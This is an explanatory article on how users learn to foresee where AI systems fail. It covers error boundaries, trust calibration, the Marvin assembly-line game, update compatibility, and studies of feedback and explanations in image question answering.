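# Foreseeing where AI systems fail as a goal of user understanding

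## What it means to foresee where an AI system will fail

A user of an AI tool can aim to know, before relying on it, on which tasks and under which conditions it will fail. This foresight matters most where a system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, a program estimates which patients are likely to return to hospital within a month, and a doctor decides what to do for each of them, or a car steers itself along a motorway, and the driver decides when to take over. No such system is always right, so the person must repeatedly decide whether to go along with it. Reliance means acting on a system's output. Over-reliance is acting on wrong outputs, under-reliance is rejecting right ones, and a person who could foresee every failure would do neither.

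Several research fields have studied the problem, each using its own terms. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, started with autopilots and factory controllers and wrote mostly about trust. Researchers in human-computer interaction wrote about users' mental models. In the late 2010s, people working on explainable AI, the effort to build systems that give reasons for their outputs, drew on both. A person can know how often a system is right, what it will answer, or when it will be wrong. These are easy to confuse, but only the last counts as foreseeing failure.

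### Error boundaries and mental models

A limitation is something a system cannot do, or does unreliably. For example, a dictation program may be unable to transcribe Welsh. A boundary condition is a circumstance that must hold for the system to perform as expected. If the same program transcribes English well in a quiet room but badly in a busy café, quiet is one of its boundary conditions.

Both are descriptions in words, and they are usually rough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave the underlying idea an exact form. Let h be a system that takes an input x and returns an output h(x). Its error boundary is a function f:

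f(x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The function f assigns each possible input the value T (true) if the system's output is correct and F (false) if it is not. A full list of the system's limitations and boundary conditions would describe f in ordinary language.

The decision boundary divides the same inputs by the answer the system gives. Suppose the hospital program recommends some patients for a costly outpatient scheme. Its decision boundary separates the patients it recommends from those it does not. There are errors on both sides of that boundary, because some of the recommended patients do not need the scheme and some of the others do. A doctor might know that the program recommends everyone over seventy with two earlier admissions, and still not know which recommendations are mistakes. Whether f is true depends on the correct answer as well as on h(x), and knowing how h behaves does not supply the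 correct answer.

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about how a system behaves, including where it fails. Bansal and colleagues represented the part about failure as a second function, m(x′) → {T, F}, which marks the inputs on which the person trusts the system to be right. Here x′ stands for the features of the case that the person can see, which may differ from the features the system uses. A doctor may know that a patient is not taking the prescribed medicine, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the program may have the latest test results and trends, which the doctor has not looked at. If the program's errors depend on something the doctor cannot see, they will look random to the doctor even if they follow a regular pattern.

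The definition has two further limits. First, f applies to only one version of one system. If a system keeps learning after release, its range of competence changes, and what a user has learned about it can go out of date. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) called this the "Moving Target Problem" in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US military research agency DARPA. Second, f requires every output to be either right or wrong. That suits a diagnosis or a loan decision, but with an essay or a piece of advice, somebody first has to decide what counts as an error.

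### What foresight is worth: an example

A numerical example shows how much the three kinds of knowledge differ. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 cases. For each case, the user sees the tool's answer and either accepts it or does the case without the tool. The user earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for doing the case without the tool. Bansal and colleagues used these payoffs in an online assembly-line game, making the penalty much larger than the reward to imitate high-stakes decisions.

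| What the user knows | What the user does | Earnings over 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is right 80% of the time | Accepts every answer | 80 × 4¢ − 20 × 16¢ = $0 |
| The tool is right 80% of the time | Accepts no answer | $0 |
| What the tool will answer in each case, but not whether it is right | Accepts every answer, or none | $0 |
| All 20 errors fall on one recognisable kind of case | Accepts the other 80 answers | 80 × 4¢ = $3.20 |

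The user who knows only the 80% rate has trust that matches the tool's reliability, which researchers call calibrated trust. They still earn nothing on average, whether they accept every answer or a random half. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it earns an average of 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, which is above zero only when p is above 0.8. In general, if a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, accepting is profitable on average when p exceeds L/(L + G).

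The example deliberately sets the tool's overall accuracy rate at exactly the break-even point. If the tool were right on 90 cases, a user who accepted everything would earn $2.00, and a user who could pick out the ten errors would earn $3.60. Knowing the accuracy rate therefore helps when it is far enough from the break-even point, because the user can then choose the better single policy for all cases. Knowing the error boundary lets the user do better than any single policy.

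That knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the user of the original tool is too cautious and refuses 40 cases, including all 20 errors. The remaining 60 right answers earn $2.40. If the user instead recognises only half of the errors and accepts everything else, the 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones earn $1.60. Under these payoffs it is better to suspect too many cases than too few, though a milder penalty could reverse the order.

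Output prediction, which means judging beforehand what answer a system will give, doesn't help here because the user sees each answer before choosing anyway and still has to judge whether it is right. A user who also knew the correct answers could work out every failure from the predicted outputs, but wouldn't need the tool. Failure prediction, which means judging beforehand whether the system will be right or wrong on a given case, separates the last row of the table from the others. Researchers have measured both kinds of prediction in an experiment with a program that answers questions about images.

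Predicting a system's output is still useful in some cases. A driver who has to act alongside an automated car needs to know whether it is about to brake, whether or not braking is correct. Mueller and colleagues list separate goals for a successful explanation: helping the user predict what the system will do, judge whether a given determination is correct, and decide when and how to rely on the system while knowing the limits of its competence.

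The $3.20 depends on the user being able to recognise where the errors fall. If all 20 errors fell on patients with a particular blood value that the user could not see, the errors would be just as regular, but the user would be back at zero. Whether anyone can foresee a system's failures therefore depends on the person and the situation as well as on the system.

### Is this only a finer kind of trust?

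*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines. It describes two kinds of mistake, which Lee and See, following earlier writers, call misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation that is failing. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is refusing automation that works, as some operators did with automatic controllers in paper mills.

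They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

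Lee and See then described how well trust fits the automation in terms of calibration, resolution, and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do; trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode on its own merits instead of trusting or distrusting the whole machine. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a new situation.

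In these terms, the user who knows only the 80% rate has good calibration but no resolution, because they trust every answer equally, whether it is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

When users only accept or reject answers, foreseeing failure looks the same as trust with high resolution and specificity. A user who fully trusts the tool on the 80 good cases and not at all on the 20 bad ones also earns $3.20, and makes the same choices as a user who foresees the failures. To that extent, the objection that the field doesn't need another concept is correct.

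They differ in what lies behind the choices, and Lee and See's own scheme has a place for the difference. They took from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude. Knowing that a tool fails on a certain kind of case is a belief, one step earlier, and the passage from the belief to the attitude can go wrong. Mueller and colleagues quote a finding of this sort by Dzindolet and colleagues from 2003: people who knew why a decision aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. They had learned something true about the aid's errors and their trust moved in the wrong direction. (Knowing why an aid errs is admittedly less than knowing when.)

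Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that supports the same conclusion. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the other participants detected 18.7%. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more study. At the least, a person's general readiness to trust machines is a poor guide to whether they will notice one failing.

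The stronger reply is that knowing when a system fails can let a person work around the failure. Low trust in a translation program on idioms gives its user a reason to stop using it on idioms, but a user who knows that it translates them word for word can rewrite "it slipped my mind" as "I forgot". The user of the dictation program can move to a quiet room. In a yes-or-no task, a user who is sure that an answer is wrong can reverse it, though the payoffs in the example don't account for this option. These workarounds all require knowing the condition on which the failure depends, and a level of trust doesn't include that information, however finely it varies.

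Trust still matters. Lee and See's central claim was that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and that level of complexity is more typical of today's AI systems than of the autopilots of 2004. A user who has learned three ways a large system fails still needs some sense of how far to trust everything else it does.

### Mental models that include failure

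Workarounds are also part of a revised definition of mental models by Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions at work and a co-author of the DARPA review. Klein had defined a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works. He, Joseph Borders and Ron Besuijen then did a field study with eight panel operators, who run petrochemical plants from a control panel. Borders recounts in ShadowBox's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* that their findings did not fit the definition, so they widened it to four components: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds, and confusions. In an interview, Farnam Street's *Gary Klein*, Klein explained the last component as anticipating confusion among the people one will work with.

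ShadowBox, the training company that Klein founded, has since applied the scheme to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a grid with four cells. Two cover how the system works and where it breaks down, and the other two cover what the user has to do to get good results and what the user is likely to misunderstand. This version has no cell for workarounds, but the company also offers a "Cognitive Tutorial", something between an instruction manual and a training module, which covers the workarounds that experts use, along with a system's boundary conditions and the errors that users commonly make. Its example is machine translation, which many people know how to use without knowing much about how and why it makes mistakes. Under the older definition, a person who could give a fair account of how the program was built would have had a good mental model of it, but that knowledge fills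 only one of the grid's four cells.

Eight operators are enough to cast doubt on a definition, but too few to show how often people hold all four kinds of knowledge or whether those who do make better decisions. They were also running chemical plants, not using AI. ShadowBox sells services built on the matrix, which gives the company a financial interest in promoting it. The matrix is best treated as a list of what to ask about. It is useful for that because it makes failure a separate topic, rather than something people are supposed to infer from knowing how a system works.

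### How researchers measure mental models

People who disagree about what a mental model contains will measure it differently. Bansal and colleagues inferred players' mental models from their choices. Players who learned where the tool erred accepted its right answers, overrode its wrong ones, and earned more as a result. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, a memo that catalogues methods for practitioners, describes a different kind of measure. The user and an expert each explain the system, and the score is the percentage of concepts, relations and propositions in the user's explanation that also appear in the expert's.

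The two measures can give different results for the same person. Someone who has learned by trial and error never to accept the tool's answer on small round objects, but does not know why, would do very well on earnings and badly on explanation. Someone who has read the technical documentation could do the reverse. Earnings are the more direct test of whether a person can foresee failure, but an explanation can show where a misunderstanding lies. *Understanding Is a Process* describes a novice mechanic who draws the layout of an engine and thinks aloud through a repair, so that an expert watching can see whether the novice lacks knowledge of the engine or of the procedure. According to the same paper, mental models are often incomplete and unstable, particularly when the system keeps changing, so any one measurement may soon be out of date.

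In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski (2025) reports an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither users' own ratings nor their scores on mental-model tests are good predictors of how well people and AI perform together, and that researchers should measure joint performance directly. The worked example suggests one possible reason. Mental models are often tested by asking people to predict a system's outputs, and a person can get full marks on such a test and still accept every wrong answer.

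The widest survey of these practices, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026), reviewed 88 empirical studies of people's mental models of AI systems. Some of the studies evaluate what users understand about one particular system, while others try to bring out the lay theories people hold about a whole class of systems, such as chatbots or AI in general. The studies also differ in what they count as a mental model. An older distinction separates functional models (how the system behaves) from structural ones (how it works inside), but many people think of AI by analogy with something familiar or as if it were a person, which fits neither category. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models, especially in studies of predictive and explainable AI and of automated vehicles. The survey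 offers nine guidelines for choosing a method more deliberately.

Researchers use the term "mental model" to mean different things. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) uses it for beliefs about whether an AI system acts on its own and whether it has feelings. These beliefs may well affect how people treat a system, but a person could hold any of them and be equally good or bad at spotting its mistakes. So when a study reports that an explanation or training improved users' mental models, users may have a better grasp of how a neural network operates, or better ideas about machine minds, without being any better at foreseeing errors. To test that, a researcher has to show people new cases and ask, before revealing the result, whether the system will get each one right.

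## An assembly-line game: learning an AI's errors from experience

The worked example took its payoffs from a game that comes close to that test, because a player who accepts an answer is betting that it is right. Box-like objects pass along an assembly line, and the player labels each one defective or not defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends a label, which the player can accept or replace by pressing a "compute" button that always gives the right label but earns nothing. The player sees features such as the object's shape, colour and size, and gets the result after every choice.

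The game generates the correct labels at random, so nobody can become good at spotting defects. Players can learn only which objects Marvin gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues designed it this way so that skill at the task would not affect the scores.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, at an average of $20 an hour. To remove people who weren't trying, they excluded workers whose scores fell in the bottom quarter. But someone who tries hard and never finds the pattern can score as badly as someone who clicks at random, so the filter probably removed some people who were trying too. The remaining workers would then look like better learners than the whole group.

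Over the rounds, these workers' average earnings moved closer to what a player with full knowledge of Marvin's errors would have earned. For example, one worker played a game in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money by accepting Marvin's answer on a small red circle, the worker began to override it on small red circles. The worker then made mistakes on small blue circles before learning to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake, on a small red circle, the worker treated all small circles alike and made no further mistakes. Most of the worker's errors came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues inferred these stages from the worker's choices, so they are a plausible reconstruction of the worker's beliefs.

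The rule "small red circles" was too narrow, which Bansal and colleagues call over-fitted. A rule can also be over-generalised, such as distrusting all small shapes. The payoffs make an over-fitted rule easier to notice, because the player soon accepts a wrong answer and loses 16 cents. A player with an over-generalised rule overrides some right answers and earns nothing, the same as for overriding a wrong answer.

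### Which patterns of error people can learn

Bansal and colleagues varied three properties that might make Marvin's errors easier or harder to learn. The first was parsimony, which means that a short rule can describe the error boundary. "Marvin fails on red squares" uses one pair of conditions, while "Marvin fails on red squares and on small circles" uses two. Workers earned more when one pair was enough. Different workers had equivalent rules with different features, such as red squares for one and blue circles for another, so the result did not depend on one colour or shape being especially noticeable.

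When a single combination of conditions described all of Marvin's errors, however, workers earned more if the combination had more conditions. Adding "red" to "small circles" lengthens the rule but narrows the group of objects it covers, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the higher earnings to the errors becoming more specific. A narrower group of errors could raise workers' earnings without being easier to discover, so earnings are an imperfect measure of learning.

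Stochasticity is the extent to which the rule has exceptions. If Marvin is wrong about every small circle and nothing else, the error boundary is non-stochastic. Errors in real systems rarely follow a rule so exactly, because the outcome may be partly random or the developers may have chosen a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong. Bansal and colleagues compared four conditions. The table adds what a player earns on average by accepting Marvin's answer, both for objects that the rule marks as suspect and for the rest.

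| Marvin's error rate inside the group | Error rate outside it | Average earnings from accepting inside | Average earnings from accepting outside | Share of workers choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16¢ | +4¢ | Rises towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13¢ | +4¢ | Rises towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10¢ | +4¢ | Rises towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13¢ | +1¢ | Stays near 50% |

Workers coped with exceptions inside the suspect group, although Bansal and colleagues report that more exceptions made it harder to trust Marvin and to learn the right rule. When errors also occurred outside the group, workers hardly improved.

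The earnings columns suggest that confusion was only part of the reason. In all four conditions, the best policy is to override Marvin inside the group and accept its answers outside it. In the last condition, though, accepting outside the group earns only 1 cent on average. A worker who gave up and pressed "compute" every time would lose very little, so workers had less to gain from finding the pattern, which was also harder to find.

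The third property was dimensionality, the number of features that describe each object. Earnings generally fell as the number of visible features rose. This may be because players with more features to watch have more explanations to rule out after each mistake, even if the extra features have nothing to do with Marvin's errors. If every feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 rules that combine two features, such as "small circles", and six features allow 60.

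A later experiment points to a fourth property, whether the pattern fits what people already expect. The Marvin studies did not vary this, and players had no particular reason to think small circles would be harder for Marvin than large squares. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people a similar game in which an AI system judged which colour of moving dots was more numerous and stated how confident it was. The numbers of dots were equal, so looking harder did not help. On each of 50 trials, people said whether the AI was right and then immediately found out. The AI was right half the time.

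When high confidence meant that the AI was probably right, people's accuracy at this rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. They did about as well when the AI was systematically overconfident or underconfident. In a fourth condition, Li and Steyvers reversed the signal, so that the AI was usually right when its confidence was low. Accuracy then rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of the participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The reversed rule was as short as the ordinary one and had as many exceptions, and people still had only one number to watch, so none of the three properties in the Marvin studies can explain the difference. It most likely comes from people's expectation that a confident adviser is reliable.

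People don't always use a system less because its errors are unexpected. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures among either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. The participants then bid to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Any difference between the effects of failures on simple and complex diagrams was small enough to be chance. The bids are weak evidence about foresight, though, because two people can bid the same amount and hold different beliefs about where the tool fails.

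Anthis and colleagues also point out that much of the earlier evidence, including the Marvin studies, comes from systems that give a simple choice of answers, and that it is unclear how well this evidence applies to systems that produce text, code or pictures. They call for experiments that vary how easily people can learn a pattern of errors. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

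### What an inexact rule costs

The original payoff example assumed that the user could identify exactly the 20 wrong answers. Suppose instead that the user's best rule flags 30 answers, including all 20 wrong ones. Accepting all 30 would gain 40 cents on the ten right answers and lose $3.20 on the wrong ones, so the user should refuse the whole group. Accepting the other 70 answers, all of them right, earns $2.80. That is 40 cents less than the original $3.20, but still far more than the user could earn by knowing only that the AI is right 80% of the time.

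Suppose developers can replace the tool with one that is right on 84 cases but whose 16 errors follow no pattern a user can recognise. The user's best policy is then to accept everything, which earns $3.36 minus $2.56, or 80 cents. The less accurate tool is worth more than three times as much, even to a user with the inexact 30-case rule. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers prefer systems whose errors fit short rules with few exceptions, and drop features that add little to accuracy. When a cleaner error boundary means lower accuracy, they advise estimating how much the team gains from the cleaner boundary and how much it loses from the lower accuracy. They also warn that making a system's errors simpler to describe may introduce more exceptions.

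### When an update moves the errors

A user can learn a good rule for when to trust an AI system and then lose the benefit when the developer releases a new version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose program predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Unaware of the change, the doctor keeps trusting the program's predictions for them.

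They tested this in the Marvin game. Players had 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the rule describing its errors stayed the same. For another, it became narrower, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so the old rule was still safe. For a third group, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right. The compatible update improved performance, but the third group did worse than players would have done with no update, because they had to learn the errors again.

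To see how large the loss might be, suppose the user in the payoff example has learned to reject the original 20 errors, and an update then reduces the errors to 15.

| Where the 15 remaining errors fall | Earnings if the user keeps the old rule | Earnings once the user learns the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 20 old errors | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| All on cases the old version got right | $0.20 | $3.40 |

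In the second row, the user refuses 20 answers that are now right and accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The update eventually earns the user an extra 20 cents, but until the user relearns the pattern, it costs $3.00 on every 100 cases. The harm therefore depends on how quickly the user notices the change.

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score. If h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one:

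C(h₁, h₂) = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that h₁ gets right

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors. In the table, the first update scores 80/80 = 1 and the second 65/80, or about 0.81. The score treats all cases alike and does not depend on what a user believes, which is useful because developers usually cannot know what each user believes. Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, which requires the new version to be right only where the old version was right and the user trusted it, because a new error does no damage on a case the user would have checked anyway.

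Ordinary training does little to keep the score high. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. More data improved every classifier, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, for one of the hospital classifiers, the better version was wrong on 60% of the cases the earlier version got right. Many routine updates are smaller than this increase in data, so the problem may usually be less severe.

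Their remedy changes what the training process penalises. A classifier normally learns by minimising a loss L, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. They add a second term:

L_c = L + λD

Here D, which they call dissonance, is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. The penalty is therefore larger for new errors than for old ones. On the three datasets, developers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a significant loss.

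### Learning without instant feedback

Marvin's players found out after every choice whether they had been right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Students answered questions about physics, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the experiment that tests the role of feedback most directly, the chatbot argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of.

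Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those with the previously reliable chatbot gave in on the fifth question, compared with 21% of those with the unreliable one. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot's skill at arguing only partly explains the results. When the system displayed an answer without any argument, 25% and 6% gave in with feedback, and 19% and 16% without.

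These students only had to notice whether an adviser was generally right or wrong, which is much simpler than finding the kind of case on which it fails. If people can't do that after four conversations without feedback, they are unlikely to discover a rule like "small circles" without it. Jones and colleagues also explain why people rarely get quick feedback in everyday use. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

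Late feedback can lead people to correct the wrong thing. In Parakh and Feigh (2026), *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 26 people played a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. They divided five aircraft between the two tasks over up to seven decisions, and saw the final score at the end. Defence timing affected the result most, and the defensive adviser's timing was poor. But after bad games, players often delayed their attacks and left the defence unchanged. No comparison group received immediate feedback, so the study cannot separate the effect of delay from the difficulty of dealing with two advisers at once.

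### Users who know the task

The Marvin game also removes the user's own ability to do the task. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 people who had some ability at their task. They were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The researchers added a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time. Participants judged 40 videos with the assistant and saw the correct answer after each one, then judged another 40 without feedback.

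Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made. Results from two groups suggest they were right to doubt it. In one group, nine of every ten errors were on stalled vessels, and in the other, nine of every ten were on flowing ones. Only 9 of the 33 people in these groups who answered the question named the right type. Most thought the errors were evenly divided.

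Participants could not directly see the pattern behind nine in ten of the errors, because it depended on whether a vessel had stalled, which was what they were trying to decide. They could see the assistant's recommendations. In the first group, 9 of the 28 "flowing" recommendations and 1 of the 12 "stalled" recommendations were wrong. A rule based on the recommendation therefore had many exceptions, with errors on both sides, like the condition in which Marvin's players hardly improved.

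The assistant still raised average accuracy from 66% to 73%, though the benefit depended on how skilled people already were. The least skilled group improved from 51% to 67%, still below the assistant's own 75%, while the most skilled stayed at 88%. The most skilled participants rejected about four-fifths of the assistant's wrong recommendations, and the least skilled rejected just over a third. An expert can reject a bad recommendation by watching the video and judging it independently, without knowing where the assistant tends to fail. But the expert has to do that checking to catch the error, whereas a player who knows about small circles can decide beforehand which of Marvin's answers to check.

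## Image question-answering: predicting failures and predicting answers

The Stall Catchers players often could not tell that the assistant was wrong, because they were unsure of the right answer themselves. Ordinary photographs largely remove that difficulty, since almost anyone can see whether it is raining in a picture. *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used photographs to measure how well people could predict both the failures and the answers of one visual question answering (VQA) system, called Vicki. The system takes a picture and a question about it, and returns a short answer.

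Vicki chose each answer from a list of 1,000, and its mistakes followed some patterns. When asked the colour of a small object such as a soda can, it might name the most prominent colour in the picture, even if there was no can. It often relied on only the first few words of a question, it counted badly, and it was very likely to answer "white" to any question that began "what color". Today's systems are far more capable, but the experiment is still useful because it tested whether ordinary people could learn such patterns and whether explanations helped.

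The researchers hired 280 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker got one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", with 100 different pictures. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others picked the exact answer they expected Vicki to give from its list. The first 50 pictures were for training, and workers in the feedback conditions learned the result after each prediction. The last 50 were the test, and nobody received feedback on them.

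| | Failure prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 58.29% (always guess "correct") | 31.43% (always guess Vicki's most common answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Gain from feedback | 13.09 points | 29.84 points |
| Share of wrong predictions that feedback removed | 35% | 38% |

Fifty examples were enough for people to form beliefs about Vicki that were still accurate for new pictures. Without feedback, workers were barely better at predicting Vicki's failures than if they had always guessed "correct", and they were worse at predicting its answers than if they had given the same answer every time.

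### Why output prediction improved more

Feedback raised output prediction by more than twice as many points as failure prediction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute this to how hard each task is for a beginner. A person predicting failure has two options and can be right more than half the time by always choosing the same one. Predicting the output means choosing from up to 1,000 options without knowing which ones Vicki gives most often. For "What time is it?", for example, workers had to discover that Vicki answered with words like "daytime" and never with a clock time.

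The two tasks also used different pictures. In the failure task, people had originally asked the question about the pictures shown. In the output task, the researchers chose pictures at random, and earlier work had found that about 79% of such random pairings make no sense, like asking the colour of an umbrella in a picture without one. Those pairings have no right answer that a beginner could use to guess Vicki's answer.

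Most of the difference seems to come from the starting points, because feedback removed a similar share of the wrong predictions in both tasks (last row of the table). People could also have gained about ten of the 30 points in output prediction by learning Vicki's most common answer to the question, without understanding how its answers vary from picture to picture.

On some questions, one of the two predictions can be easier to make than the other. Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed. A worker who knew this could predict most of the answers without looking at the picture, but had to check it for rain to predict the failures. With "How many people are there?", a worker who knew that Vicki counted badly could expect a mistake on a crowded beach without knowing what number Vicki would give.

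### Explanations that made no measurable difference

Some workers also saw one of three kinds of explanation before predicting:

- **Confidence bars** showed how probable Vicki rated each of its top five answers, with the answers themselves hidden. One tall bar meant that a single answer was far ahead.
- **Attention maps** marked the parts of the picture, and the words of the question, to which Vicki gave most weight while computing its answer.
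- **Grad-CAM maps** also highlighted parts of the picture, but a separate technique produced them by working backwards from Vicki's preferred answer to the regions that had most influence on it.

The researchers tried showing explanations throughout, only during training, and only during the test to workers who had received no feedback. None of these led to a statistically significant improvement in either task. With 280 people divided among many conditions, they could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the gain from feedback.

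One possible reason is that the explanations did not contain the necessary information. The researchers trained programs to predict Vicki's failures, and a program that used only the top five confidence values was right 61.43% of the time, hardly better than always guessing "correct", so the confidence bars contained little information that could help anyone predict failures. A program that used the Grad-CAM maps and the words of the question reached 73.14%, so the maps probably did contain useful information. However, that program had learned from far more than 50 examples, and a person looking at one map at a time may not see a pattern that a program can find in a large dataset.

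People may also find patterns that aren't there. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues piloted the task on themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and imagine regularities. Marvin's players made a similar mistake when they settled on "small red circles", but they had only a few features to choose from. People can read many more rules, most of them wrong, into a heat map of a photograph.

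### Systems that could not see colour

Written explanations should be easier to interpret than heat maps. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations would expose a defect that should be obvious. Three systems answered questions about photographs and computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and gave a reason for each answer. For half of the items, the researchers secretly turned the picture grey before giving it to the system, while participants always saw it in colour.

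Eighty people saw the answers alone, and another 80 saw the same answers with explanations. After each item, they rated from 1 to 5 the system's ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials, its understanding of the scene, and its overall competence. The researchers chose only questions that the system answered correctly when the image was in colour and incorrectly when it was in grey, so they could attribute each error to the missing colour.

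The researchers expected people without explanations to rate all the abilities about equally low when the system had received a grey picture. They expected people with explanations to recognise that colour was the problem and lower their ratings of colour recognition and overall competence, while keeping their other ratings fairly stable. This group would rate overall competence higher than people without explanations, and colour recognition the same or lower.

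| Average rating (1 to 5) | Grey input, answer only | Grey input, with explanation | Colour input, answer only | Colour input, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Materials | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| General scene | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

With grey input, explanations raised every rating. The higher ratings for shapes and materials may have been fair, because the systems could still detect those, but the higher rating for colour was a mistake, since they had received no colour. Participants did rate colour below shapes, materials and scene, but they also did so without explanations, so the wrong answers alone had given them a clue. The gap was only slightly wider with explanations.

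An example shows how the explanations hid the defect. Asked what season a photograph showed, one system answered "summer" for the colour version, explaining that the grass was green and the trees cast shadows. For the grey version, it answered "fall" but still mentioned green trees, apparently because the word "green" often goes with "trees". A reader would naturally conclude that the system could see green.

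The explanations did not persuade people that the wrong answers were right. Participants marked 1,157 of about 1,280 grey-input answers as wrong when they had explanations, and 1,129 when they didn't. They also noticed that the explanations did not match the images, giving them average consistency scores between 1.5 and 2.0, but the explanations still raised their opinion of the systems' abilities.

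Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations increase perceived competence regardless of how well a system performs, but their results better support the narrower claim that explanations made systems look more capable when they were failing. In the colour columns, where the answers were right, ratings were already near the top of the scale, and the rating for overall competence was slightly lower with explanations. The study also gave people little chance to learn about any one system. Each participant saw a mixture of systems and of grey and colour inputs, and nobody had to predict how a system would answer a question about a new picture. Someone who read 50 explanations from a single colour-blind system might eventually have worked out what was wrong.

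### What an explanation of one answer leaves out

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local explanations, which explain one output, from global explanations, which explain a model's behaviour as a whole. Heat maps and "because" sentences are local. An error boundary covers every possible input, so a user who has a local explanation still has to work out which feature of the case caused the error and which other cases share it. Suppose Vicki gets the colour of an umbrella wrong and the map highlights the umbrella. The map is compatible with a fault that affects umbrellas, small objects, or pictures taken in the evening.

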